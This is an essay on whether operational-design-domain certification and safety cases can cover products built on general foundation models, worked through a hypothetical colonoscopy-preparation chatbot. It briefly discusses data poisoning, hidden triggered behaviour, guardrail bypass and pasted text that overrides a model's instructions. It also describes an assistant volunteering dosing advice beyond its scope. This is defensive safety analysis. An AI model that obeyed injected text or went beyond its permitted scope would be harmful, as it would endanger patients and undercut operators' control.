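# Can operational design domain assurance work for products built on general foundation models?

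## How a product is certified for a limited use, and what a general base model changes

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which an automated system should work safely. The term comes from automated driving, and engineers now also apply it to ships, trains and farm robots. A company may be unable to show that its car drives itself safely on every road and in all weather, but still be able to show it for dry motorways at low speed. A regulator can then approve the car for those conditions alone. Safety engineers look for whatever could make the system fail within the ODD, test it there, and argue in a document called a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

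This method developed around machines with one job. Many narrow products now run on a general foundation model, a large AI model that its developer trained on a broad range of text, images or both. Such a model can translate, write software, draft contracts and discuss medicine, whether or not the product needs those abilities. The company selling the product still wants a certificate for the narrow use. Whether the old method can support one depends on what a certifier would have to know, and on whether anyone can establish it when the model can do much more than the job requires.

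### Stated conditions, and what happens when they end

The usual vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineers' association SAE International defines terms for driving automation. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or feature. These conditions can concern weather, geography or time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. One example is a system that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another of its examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

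Such limits usually reflect a weakness in the vehicle. According to Hawkins in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, the car may not perceive its surroundings well enough, as when low sun blinds a camera, or it may not be able to act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. After defining the limits, the developer must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the limits, Hawkins advises considering narrower ones.

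Monitoring detects when the system leaves its ODD, and what happens next depends on the level of automation. At SAE's Level 3, the system drives and monitors its own performance but relies on a person who stays ready to take over. If a Level 3 traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. At Level 4, the system has to manage without that person. If it leaves its ODD or something fails, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Draft UN guidance, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs,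 a website that tracks vehicle rules, mentions other possible responses, including leaving the highway, driving to the nearest parking spot or stopping in lane. A car stopped in a live lane is hardly safe in the ordinary sense, but this may be the least bad option available.

A condition that an ODD requires can also disappear briefly. For example, a feature that needs visible lane lines may cross a short stretch where they have worn away, steering by its map or by the car in front. SAE does not necessarily count this as leaving the ODD. If the lines stay hidden for longer, the system prompts the person to take over.

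Companies word the ODDs of real products loosely. Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum found this in *ODD-diLLMma* when they read the public descriptions of ten commercial driving systems from General Motors, Tesla and comma.ai. General Motors rules out rain for its Super Cruise system and comma.ai rules out heavy rain, but neither wording specifies an amount of rain. Several descriptions exclude "sharp" curves without giving a radius.

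The three researchers then judged 1,500 road images against the eleven written conditions for openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. On half of the images, versions of the software disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45 degrees, which the researchers took as a sign that at least one version had failed. In comma.ai's own two datasets, 30.8% and 26.4% of these presumed failures were inside the ODD. The figures are weak evidence of how often the software fails on the road, because the researchers deliberately filled half the sample with disagreements, and the version in error may have been an outdated one. They do suggest that failures are not confined to the limits of the ODD. The written conditions also failed to exclude an image of a hiking trail.

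### Hazards with nothing broken

Two standards cover most causes of hazards in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns faults, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, that stop the electronics from behaving as designed. It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) wrote ISO 21448 for the hazards that remain when every component works perfectly. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in a system's specification or performance. ISO says this is particularly important for machine learning. The 2022 text is still current, although the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is under review.

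ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, which might not say what the car should do at an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as with a sensor whose range is too short. An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without hurting anyone. It leads to hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, which is a specific circumstance in use. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in telling signs from vehicles, and the triggering condition is whatever it was about that sign and that stretch of highway that led to the mistake.

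People can also create the triggering condition, for example when a driver switches on a highway feature in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. ISO calls this direct misuse and expects engineers to plan for it when they could reasonably foresee it. Indirect misuse does not trigger the hazardous behavior but makes the outcome worse, as when a driver who should be watching the road falls asleep. The standard does not cover cyberattacks, which have their own standard, or deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

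Engineers cannot list every scenario, and the standard has a scheme for that difficulty. Two questions sort the scenarios inside an ODD: whether the engineers know about them, and whether they are hazardous. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set them out, the answers give four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
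| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario in area 2, engineers can improve a sensor, change the software or restrict the function. In area 3, they first have to find the hazardous scenarios through long test drives, simulation and reports from cars already on the road. Each one they find moves into area 2.

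The developer also has to decide what level of safety is acceptable and how much testing is enough to show it. ISO's examples include an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as one accident per given number of kilometres, and a matching test target, such as a set number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour. Deciding how large that target must be is hard even for cars, and harder when the input can be any text or image.

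### The safety case

The results of this work go into the safety case. *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines the term as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

A claim is a statement that the developer wants a reviewer to accept, for example that a freeway feature keeps a safe distance from the car in front in slow traffic. The evidence might be logs from track tests and simulated drives. The argument connects the two, and here it would have to give reasons to think that the tests resemble the traffic the car will meet. Such reasons usually make the claim more or less probable rather than proving it, so a reviewer can accept every log as genuine and still reject the claim.

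On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules are based on a safety-case approach and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) was still circulating the text to governments, which may object or decline to apply it.

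### A general model with a narrow job

A product's base model is the general foundation model it runs on. Machine-learning researchers often use the term only for a model that has had just its first round of training. For certification, it is more useful to mean the model as the product's maker receives it, usually after its developer has also trained it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Everything the model can do depends on its weights, which are billions of internal numbers set by training. The weights are not sorted by subject, so the maker of a travel product cannot simply remove the ones for medicine.

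Prompting is the cheapest way to build on such a model. The company writes instructions in ordinary language, and its software places them before the user's input. This doesn't change the model's weights. The model receives the instructions and the input as text, and its reply depends on both.

Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's weights. The company continues training the model on its own examples, often questions paired with the answers it wants, until the model's replies resemble those answers. This usually takes a small fraction of the effort of the original training. Fine-tuning changes what the model tends to do, but only experiments can show whether it also removes capabilities the model already had.

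With either technique the company is after scoping, which means making a general model answer requests within the intended use and refuse the rest.

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer questions from patients preparing for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. The bowel has to be empty, so patients restrict their diet beforehand and drink a strong laxative at set times. The clinic prompts a general language model with its leaflet and a page of instructions. The assistant may explain what to eat, when to drink the laxative and when to arrive, but it must not advise on changing medicines.

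The clinic has good reason for the ban, because whether to skip or continue a dose depends on the drug, the patient and the procedure, and a clinician should decide. If a patient eats almost nothing, the usual dose of insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but skipping it can cause dangerously high blood sugar. Continuing blood thinners may cause bleeding if the doctor removes a polyp, but stopping them may lead to a stroke. The hazard is therefore that the assistant tells a patient on insulin or blood thinners to skip or continue a dose.

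This can happen without any malfunction, which makes it a problem of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The functional insufficiency is the model's tendency to answer medical questions helpfully even when its instructions forbid answering them. A triggering condition might be a message from a patient who won't be eating breakfast tomorrow and asks whether the usual 20 units of insulin are still all right.

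The four areas also apply here. A question about when to start the laxative is in area 1. "Should I stop my warfarin?" is in area 2, since any careful tester would think of it. Area 3 contains whatever the testers missed, perhaps a photograph of a pill box or a family nickname for a drug.

Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a patient is refused an answer and tries again by asking what most people do. A certifier would do better to count this as foreseeable misuse, because the patient means no harm and any clinic could predict it. A developer might want to class it with the abuse that ISO excludes, because it is deliberate and goes against the intended use.

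### Limits on conditions and limits on function

The Ministry of Defence's definition refers to a given application and a given environment. The application corresponds to the intended use, which limits the product's function by stating the task, users and setting for which a company offers it and a certifier approves it. The environment corresponds to the ODD, which limits the conditions in which the product operates.

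The distinction between a system's operating conditions and its function matters little in driving. SAE International defines a feature as a system's functionality at a given level of automation within a particular ODD, and that functionality is always some part of the same driving task. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. If a freeway feature is used on a city street, the conditions change but it still performs the same function of steering and braking, though less well.

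The assistant can get into trouble even when every condition in its ODD holds. The clinic can limit the ODD to adult patients with a booking, writing in English, in the week before the procedure, at hours when a nurse answers the phone. A patient who meets all of these conditions can still go from asking about soup to asking about insulin in a single sentence, and no check on the date, the language or the patient's identity would detect the change. The patient has made an out-of-scope request, which is a request for something outside the intended use, and the base model has the out-of-scope capability to meet it. A freeway feature encounters many conditions outside its ODD but has very few abilities outside its function, whereas most of a general model's abilities are outside the function it is used for.

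The limit on function is also harder to write down. Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that curvature can be physically measured, so a carmaker could define a sharp curve exactly. No comparable measure separates explaining how to prepare from advising on medicines. The laxative is itself a medicine. The assistant also has to explain the clinic's leaflet, and many clinics' leaflets tell patients to stop iron tablets some days beforehand, which is advice on changing a medicine. The clinic will have to write exceptions, and each one adds a distinction that the model could get wrong.

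A developer could list the permitted topics in the ODD as one more condition, but that would blur a useful distinction between the conditions an assistant works under and the topics it handles. Testing it in every dialect and at every hour of the day provides evidence about those conditions, but not about how the assistant handles questions about insulin.

### The claims a certificate needs

A certificate for the assistant needs three claims. The in-domain claim is that the product is acceptably safe inside its ODD and intended use, so that a patient who asks about diet or the laxative gets a correct answer. The boundary claim is that the product stays inside its limits, or detects leaving them and falls back safely. These two claims cover everything Hawkins asks a carmaker to demonstrate. The unused-function claim is that the base model's out-of-scope capabilities cannot cause harm through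 the product. Hawkins's list does not include this third claim, which is hardly needed for cars.

The boundary claim is already harder to make for the assistant than for a car, because it is not obvious what the assistant should fall back to. A car can park and be mostly out of danger, but if the assistant refuses to answer at ten in the evening before the procedure, the patient still has to decide what to do about their insulin. Telling everyone to keep taking their medicines as usual until they have spoken to the clinic is not a safe fallback either, because telling a patient to continue a dose is half of the hazard. The closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is a nurse on the phone. That puts the assistant closer to SAE's Level 3 than to Level 4, since its safety depends on a person who is ready to take over. The ODD should therefore exclude the night if no nurse is available to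 answer then.

The unused-function claim is where a general model differs most from older products. Compare a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, and suppose that this one marks each frame of a colonoscopy video as "polyp" or "no polyp". Mathematically it is a function

f : X → {polyp, no polyp},

where X is the set of all possible images. Given a picture of a stomach, or of a cat, it still returns one of the two labels. A wrong label can do serious harm, but that harm falls under the in-domain claim if the image belonged to the ODD, and under the boundary claim if it did not. Almost nothing remains for the unused-function claim. A doctor might read "no polyp" as proof that the bowel is healthy, which the label was never meant to show, but with only two outputs a certifier can think through such cases one by one.

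The assistant takes in text and returns text. If its model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible replies exactly 200 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest include the leaflet's advice, an insulin schedule and a convincing letter from a bank. The danger comes from the model's ability to pick out the fluent, plausible replies and fit them to the person asking. The number of possible replies does not make the product dangerous by itself, since a random-word generator could in principle produce the same strings.

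| Claim | Polyp classifier | Clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Labels are accurate enough on images from the approved camera and patients | Answers about diet, laxative and arrival are correct |
| Boundary | It flags blurred images or another organ and leaves them to the doctor | It recognises a question about changing medicines and passes the patient to a nurse |
| Unused-function | Almost nothing to show, with two labels as the only outputs | Dosing advice, and whatever else the base model can write, cannot do harm through the product |

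The unused-function claim is needed in addition to the boundary claim, because the model can use its other capabilities even if the assistant catches every out-of-scope request. Suppose a patient asks which clear drinks are all right and mentions having diabetes. The request is within the intended use, so a check on requests would correctly let it through. The model then answers the question and adds, unasked, that people usually halve their insulin that morning. A freeway feature has no comparable way to go beyond its intended use while operating within its limits.

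A developer can support the unused-function claim by showing that the model lacks the capability or that something else, such as a guard, prevents it from causing harm. A guard is a separate component that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those outside set limits. How much the developer has to show also depends on what the clinic connects to the assistant. If the assistant can only write to patients, it can cause harm only through words that somebody reads and acts on. If it can also move appointments or send messages to a pharmacy, the claim has to cover whatever the model could do with those connections. The clinic's page of instructions makes some replies less likely but doesn't remove any capability or block any output, so a certifier would want to know how much less likely those replies become.

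## The argument for and against certifying one use at a time

A certifier who wants to know how often the clinic's assistant will give dosing advice must first decide whether to assess the base model, across everything it can do for any user, or the assistant, with its leaflet, its patients and its nurse on the phone. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues for assessing the product in its stated use, and doubts that anyone can assess a general model in any other way. Researchers who study medical-device law warn that a product built on such a model may have no stable use to assess, because a user can change what it does by typing a different question.

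### No certificate for a generic aircraft

Most AI audits cover a system's general properties but not where people will use it or for what purpose. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that without this information, the risks of a general model are impossible to assess in practice, because it has so many possible applications, each with its own hazards. She wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023 and posted it on arXiv in June 2026.

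Suppose a model gets 2% of factual questions wrong. That error rate might be acceptable in a product that recommends films, but hardly in one that explains when to drink a laxative, and a certifier cannot tell from the score which questions the model gets wrong. To address this, Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Once the developer has stated who will use the product, where and for what, an assessor can work through the ways it could hurt those people. She wants a separate risk assessment for every intended use, even when several uses share a hazard, because the hazard's causes and consequences may differ between them.

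Khlaaf's main comparison is with aviation. In type certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against the airworthiness requirements for that design. There is no standard method for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf concludes that certifying one product that uses a general model doesn't require working out how to evaluate the model on every conceivable task. The clinic, for example, needs evidence about bowel preparation but not about contract law.

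The comparison holds only in part. An aircraft's physical design limits what it can do, whatever a passenger says to it, whereas the clinic would have to keep its product within the certified use itself. Aviation authorities also certify engines separately, but this is a weak precedent for certifying the base model as a component. An engine has one function, so its certificate can state the thrust it delivers and the limits within which it does so, but nobody could write such a short description of a base model.

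### One row of the hazard table

Khlaaf separates what a system should do from what it must not do while doing it. A driverless car, for example, should be in the correct lane before a turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. For the assistant, the two requirements might be that it should answer questions about the preparation and must not tell anyone what to do about a medicine. A base model that its developer has trained to be helpful could do very well on the first and badly on the second.

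To find such hazards, Khlaaf divides the ODD into five categories, which assessors can extend:

- Application or domain is the field the product serves. Her list of seventeen includes law, finance and human health.
- Users and agents are all the people involved, including end users, the people whose data went into training, the workers who labelled it and anyone who supervises the system.
- Vector is the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as training data, source code or the user interface.
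- Protected characteristics include age, race, disability, language and health status. Khlaaf gives them a category because most of the harms that researchers have identified fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- Assets are what the organisation has at stake, including its data, money, equipment and staff.

The categories become columns in a hazard table. Assessors go through them in combination, ask what could go wrong, and give each hazard a row. In one of Khlaaf's own rows, the training images for a skin cancer classifier under-represent some groups of patients. The trigger is its use on skin that is not white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The insulin hazard would fill a row like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

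| Column | Entry for the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: a general model with written instructions |
| Hazard | The assistant tells a patient to take, reduce or skip a dose of insulin |
| Trigger event | A patient who won't be eating breakfast mentions the usual 20 units |
| Application or domain | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user (the patient); human in the loop (the nurse) |
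| Vector | Input data |
| Protected characteristic | Health status |
| Assets | AI system components (the base model) |
| Potential effects | Dangerously low or high blood sugar, possibly death |
| Risk index | 1, followed by an unknown letter |
| Recommended mitigations | Instructions, a guard on replies, transfer to the nurse |
| Risk index afterwards | 1, followed by an unknown letter |

The risk index combines a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the skin cancer hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. The clinic can confidently rate severity as 1, because a wrong dose of insulin can kill, but it has no basis for choosing the frequency letter.

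Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an unsolved problem and puts the likelihood of a hazard outside the scope of her paper. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part wears out, but software fails because of its design, and in machine learning the design determines only how the model learns, not what it learns. Guessing a probability range doesn't help much either. In another of her examples, biased output is rated "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. If a dangerous reply had that probability in each conversation, a clinic with 5,000 conversations a year could expect anywhere from 5 to 500 of them.

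The gap also affects the last row of the table. Khlaaf wants assessors to recalculate the index after each mitigation and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. Without a letter from before and after the clinic added its page of instructions, it cannot show that they reduced the risk.

Khlaaf returned to the matter with Myers West, a colleague from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues that "how safe is safe enough?" needs a numerical answer before anyone writes a safety case. Their example is the scale of safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions. At level 2, a function may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100 of the times the system needs it. At level 4, the range is between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000. They want society to choose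 the acceptable risk through democratic deliberation, and object to AI companies choosing it themselves. The clinic would then have a target, but would still have to find out whether the assistant meets it.

### A list of hazards is not a limit on behaviour

Suppose one patient asks when to start the laxative and another asks whether to halve the insulin. Khlaaf's categories put both questions under human health, end user and input data, so the five columns don't distinguish the permitted question about the laxative from the forbidden one about insulin. She invites assessors to add finer categories, and the clinic could split human health into explaining the preparation and advising on medicines. This spreadsheet change would usefully record where the limit lies, but it would not affect what the model writes.

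A car also has to detect when it leaves its ODD, so the ODD must be defined precisely enough to determine whether present conditions fall inside it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) therefore derives bounded, deterministic ODDs from data, so that both designers and monitors can use them.

Khlaaf's categories help engineers look for hazards, but they give a monitor very little to check. "Application" is the intended use, while "protected characteristics" and "assets" mostly identify who or what could be harmed. "Users and agents" includes the labellers, and one of her example rows concerns the distress they may feel when reading hateful material during training, before the product has any operating conditions.

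The categories also form a tree, with subcategories under each one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex ODDs need a more general structure, and describes ontologies, which also record the logical relations between things. The insulin hazard is such a relation, between fasting and the usual dose. Khlaaf does tell assessors to consider how the categories interact, so a careful assessor would probably find this case, but would have to think of it themselves.

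Her taxonomy therefore limits what a certifier has to analyse without changing what the assistant can do. It helps with the in-domain claim, but the boundary claim and the unused-function claim need evidence from other sources.

### When a question changes the use

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer states a device's intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then estimates the risks, adds controls and monitors the device after sale. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls this "forward-walking", because each step depends on the one before, so a vague intended use undermines every later step. The paper argues that this approach fails for general language models, even those adapted with medical data.

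Their example is a tool for general practitioners, who upload a patient's records and chest X-ray and type a request. The manufacturer intends it to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. The intended use excludes emergency care and leaves decisions about follow-up, such as a CT scan, to the doctor. On paper, this is a careful statement of intended use and conditions.

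Certifying one use at a time is difficult when doctors can type any request into the tool. One doctor asks for a report on suspected lung cancer, while another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, a pocket of pus in the lung. The model can respond to both, and may also mention empyema, which is pus between the lung and the chest wall. Onitiu and colleagues conclude that the intended use has then grown to include patients with any kind of lung disease. They add that a small change of wording can change the answer, and that if a doctor leaves something out of the notes, the tool may confirm what they already suspected.

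The manufacturer can also create new hazards by trying to control old ones. In the example, human reviewers notice that the tool invents symptoms missing from the patient's notes. The symptoms suggest pneumonia, and the tool then misdiagnoses empyema. The manufacturer cannot estimate how often this will happen, so it has to rank the hazard by severity alone. The whole tool looks unreliable if the manufacturer assumes the worst outcome, but assuming a mild one means accepting a risk it doesn't understand. It then trains the model further on reviewers' ratings and worked examples. More examples of empyema may slightly improve the model's reasoning about the disease, but the model still invents symptoms, and the manufacturer has now trained it for a disease outside its intended use.

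Other risks appear only once many doctors are using the tool. It may be used for patient groups and diseases for which the manufacturer never validated it, and a big enough change could require a new assessment. The regulation's monitoring concentrates on malfunctions and serious injuries. This suits a language model badly, because the tool can invent a symptom while working much as it did when it was approved.

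The three researchers overstate their case somewhat when they describe the model as learning new uses in the field. A deployed model normally has fixed weights, and whatever it picks up from one doctor's prompt does not carry over when another doctor uses it. Unless the manufacturer updates it, its abilities after a year are the same as at the start, but more people will have tried things with it. A new use that occurs once in 50,000 conversations will probably not turn up in 5,000 test conversations, but at a million conversations a year it will occur about twenty times.

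Their claim about new intended uses also fails to distinguish what a manufacturer offers from what a user gets. EU law generally goes by the manufacturer's purpose. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a review of AI in brain cancer care, a general AI tool does not become a medical device just because somebody else uses it as one. By the same reasoning, the doctor who asks about an abscess has used the tool off-label, not changed its intended use. Under the regulation, manufacturers are already expected to foresee misuse and to watch for it after sale. But even if the use is classed as off-label, the doctor still has a fluent answer about an abscess from a tool that nobody validated for abscesses.

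### Working backward from what the model can do

Onitiu and colleagues propose a remedy called "backward-walking", named after a computer science method in which a program starts from a possible conclusion and searches for facts that would support it. The manufacturer starts with a rough use in mind, such as detecting lung cancer, but before committing to it investigates what the model can do within one kind of language task, such as answering questions, and which uses the results would justify.

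In this investigation, the manufacturer works out which questions the tool can handle, how doctors should phrase them and when the answers meet a clinical need. It documents the trade-offs, including which errors its controls reduce and why the remaining ones are tolerable for a particular task. It also plans for risks that will appear only in wide use, for example by adding a separate layer that checks the model's statements in real time. The manufacturer then uses the results to define the intended use more precisely, and still follows the usual steps of estimating, controlling and monitoring risk.

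The clinic could start by testing the assistant on a few hundred messages from past patients. Staff might find that it gives reliable advice about food when the patient takes no regular medicines, but gives unrequested advice about doses whenever somebody mentions diabetes. The clinic could then offer the assistant only to patients who take no regular medicines, and assess that restricted product in the ordinary way.

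This is closer to existing safety practice than the name suggests, and resembles Hawkins's advice that carmakers narrow an ODD when the evidence is insufficient. The three researchers add a warning against writing the intended use first and treating it as settled.

Their method has a weak point at the start. "Answering questions" covers nearly everything a language model does, and a manufacturer that explored all of it would face the endless evaluation that Khlaaf wanted to avoid. The rough use must already be narrow before the backward walk can begin, so the method depends on a provisional version of what it is meant to produce. They accept this and present the method as a complement to the current process.

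### Enforcing the scope

Suppose the manufacturer of the lung cancer tool replaces the text box with one button, marked "assess for suspected lung cancer", and the screen can display only "refer" or "do not refer". The base model is the same, but nobody can now ask it about an abscess, so most of the problem of multiplying uses is gone. That part of the objection therefore concerns the text box rather than general models, and an interface can enforce an intended use even when the underlying model is very general.

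The invented symptoms would still be a problem, because they could lead to a wrong referral for a 60-year-old with a cough, the kind of patient the manufacturer had in mind. This means the claim that the product works within its domain does not hold, and narrowing the domain would not fix that.

Patients preparing for a colonoscopy need to ask questions in their own words, so the clinic's assistant would lose most of its value if a button replaced its text box. The clinic therefore has to keep the assistant within its permitted use while still accepting free text, and trials have found that instructions alone do not keep a model within a medical scope. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) seek a middle way between banning such products and approving them without proper scrutiny. They endorse earlier proposals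 that a health application should have a clear intended purpose and guardrails that restrict its output to that purpose. They also expect a narrow product to be easier to validate because its developers can more easily identify what to measure.

The objection still partly holds where the permitted task requires the excluded knowledge. A good tool for detecting lung cancer on X-rays has to consider an abscess, as a doctor would, because the two can look alike. Similarly, the assistant must know enough about insulin to recognise that "my usual 20 units" is a question for the nurse. Limiting the products by topic would therefore make both worse. The limit has to apply to what the product does with the knowledge. For example, the assistant may recognise a question about insulin and pass it on, but must not answer it. Such a rule is harder to write and test than a list of subjects.

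The objection therefore doesn't rule out certification for one use. But a written statement of intended use doesn't guarantee that the product will stay within that use, so the certifier needs separate evidence that it does.

### When the base model itself may be unacceptable

Freyer and colleagues also describe a stricter proposal, that developers should not build health applications on models that nobody intended or authorised for healthcare. They noted in January 2025 that this would exclude most language models then available. The proposal would rule out the clinic's assistant no matter how well the assistant kept to its subject.

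Khlaaf has moved part of the way towards this view, at least for military systems. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, examine the use of commercial foundation models for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They argue that attackers could get past any fine-tuning or guardrails that a military adds to such a model. Attackers might also have planted harmful examples in the web pages the model learned from, or given it a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. The military could not easily find out, because commercial developers do not keep a full record of where their data came from or who worked on it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models. Militaries have not taken this advice, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down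 an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's general model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

She still supports assessing one application at a time. In their 2025 paper, she and Myers West repeat the comparison with type certification and add that training a model for general tasks increases the number of ways it can fail. In a September 2026 article for *Nature*, according to a summary by the AI Now Institute, she again pointed to aviation, this time as an industry with independent oversight and meaningful penalties. But she no longer seems to think a well-defined use is enough. In 2023 she treated the lack of an operational envelope as the main obstacle to assessing a general model. By 2024 she thought that for some uses the model's origins might disqualify it, however the developer defined its envelope.

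The military argument applies only partly to the clinic. Evidence that a determined attacker can always get past the guardrails is of little use for estimating how often a patient will get past them by accident, and few people have a reason to sabotage a product that gives advice about laxatives. But the clinic has the same problem with records. Onitiu and colleagues note that an open-source language model inside a medical device would often count as "software of unknown provenance", a category for third-party components, and the manufacturer would have to analyse it as such. They admit that their method depends on model developers releasing more technical information than manufacturers now get. Updates are a further problem, as they are for aircraft makers. If the developer replaces the base model, the clinic's evidence describes a design that is no longer in use.

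## Listing dangerous conditions and testing for them when any text or image can be the input

A carmaker that needed this kind of evidence would follow ISO 21448. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) lists the standard's main steps as finding the triggering conditions, reducing the risk, planning the tests, checking the known hazards and searching for unknown ones. The clinic can take the same steps with its assistant, and the early ones go fairly well.

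### The clinic's analysis

The analysis starts with the function and the hazard, which the clinic has already written down. The assistant's function is to explain the preparation, and the hazard is that it gives advice on an insulin dose. The assistant's input is a block of text containing the clinic's instructions, the leaflet, the chat so far and the patient's latest message.

The clinic next lists the functional insufficiencies. One is in the specification. The leaflet includes an instruction to stop taking iron tablets, but nobody has written down what the assistant should do about a multivitamin that contains iron. The others are in the model's performance, and the clinic has to guess at these because it can't identify them by inspecting the model's weights. It might suspect that the model focuses on the main subject of a message and handles the rest poorly, or that it follows its instructions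 less reliably in some languages or as a chat gets longer. The model may also confuse the clinic's text with text that a patient has supplied.

Each suspicion suggests a triggering condition and a way to test for it:

| Triggering condition | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine named in passing | "Can I have apple juice with my morning insulin?" | Add a medicine to questions that the assistant may answer |
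| A second language | An English chat in which the patient asks about insulin in Polish | Ask the same question in every language the clinic's patients speak |
| A long chat | Insulin first comes up in the fortieth message | Ask the same question after 1, 10 and 40 messages |
| A pasted leaflet | Another hospital's leaflet says to halve the insulin, and the patient asks whether that looks right | Paste in leaflets that contradict the clinic's own |

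The second row also shows a gap in the ODD, which requires patients to write in English. The clinic has to decide whether one Polish sentence puts the chat outside the ODD.

Staff can now run a few hundred chats for each row and count the replies that contain dosing advice. If they find any, they change the product and test again. A change that fixes one row can cause problems elsewhere. An instruction to pass every message that names a medicine to the nurse would fix the first row, but the laxative is a medicine, so the nurse would get most of the chats. An instruction to ignore pasted text would fix the last row, but the assistant could no longer help someone who pastes in a line from the clinic's leaflet and asks what "clear fluids" means.

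After a few rounds the clinic may have the four conditions under control. It then has to estimate the residual risk, including the risk from every condition missing from the table.

### Where the list stops being finite

For comparison, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the hazard that a self-parking car hits a pedestrian, and traces it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause it. The branches end in conditions that engineers can measure: light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, fog by visibility distance, and speed in kilometres per hour.

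They divide each quantity into bands, with two for the car's own lights, five for the light around it, three for rain, five for fog, three for snow and three for speed. That makes 1,350 combinations. Some hardly ever occur, but a simulator could run them all. They also use simulated drives to adjust the limits, and one resulting rule limits speed to 43.79 km/h for certain combinations of light, fog and sun angle.

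The parking car's camera, like a patient writing a message, can produce more inputs than anyone could list. But a few physical quantities account for much of the danger, and each can be measured on a scale. If the car detects pedestrians when visibility is 100 metres and when it is 300, it will probably detect them at 200. Insulin and warfarin are not points on such a scale, so passing tests on both is weak evidence about how the product will handle a third drug.

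The clinic could still try to count the possible conditions. The four rows of its table cover 300 medicines, 30 languages, ten chat lengths and 50 leaflets that a patient might paste in, which already makes 4.5 million combinations. Patients can phrase each one in many ways, and they can also do things that no row covers, such as asking on behalf of a parent or sending a photograph of a pill box.

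The clinic therefore learns less from each discovery than a carmaker does. When engineers find that a car fails in fog of a certain thickness, they can usually rule out all thicker fog too, which moves all those scenarios from the unknown hazardous area to the known one. A tester who finds that "my usual 20 units" draws out dosing advice has learned about one sentence. Staff can try similar sentences, but they don't know where the dangerous region ends or how many other such regions exist. Even after a month of testing that finds failures, the unknown hazardous area may be about as large as before.

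### Measured limits for models that drive

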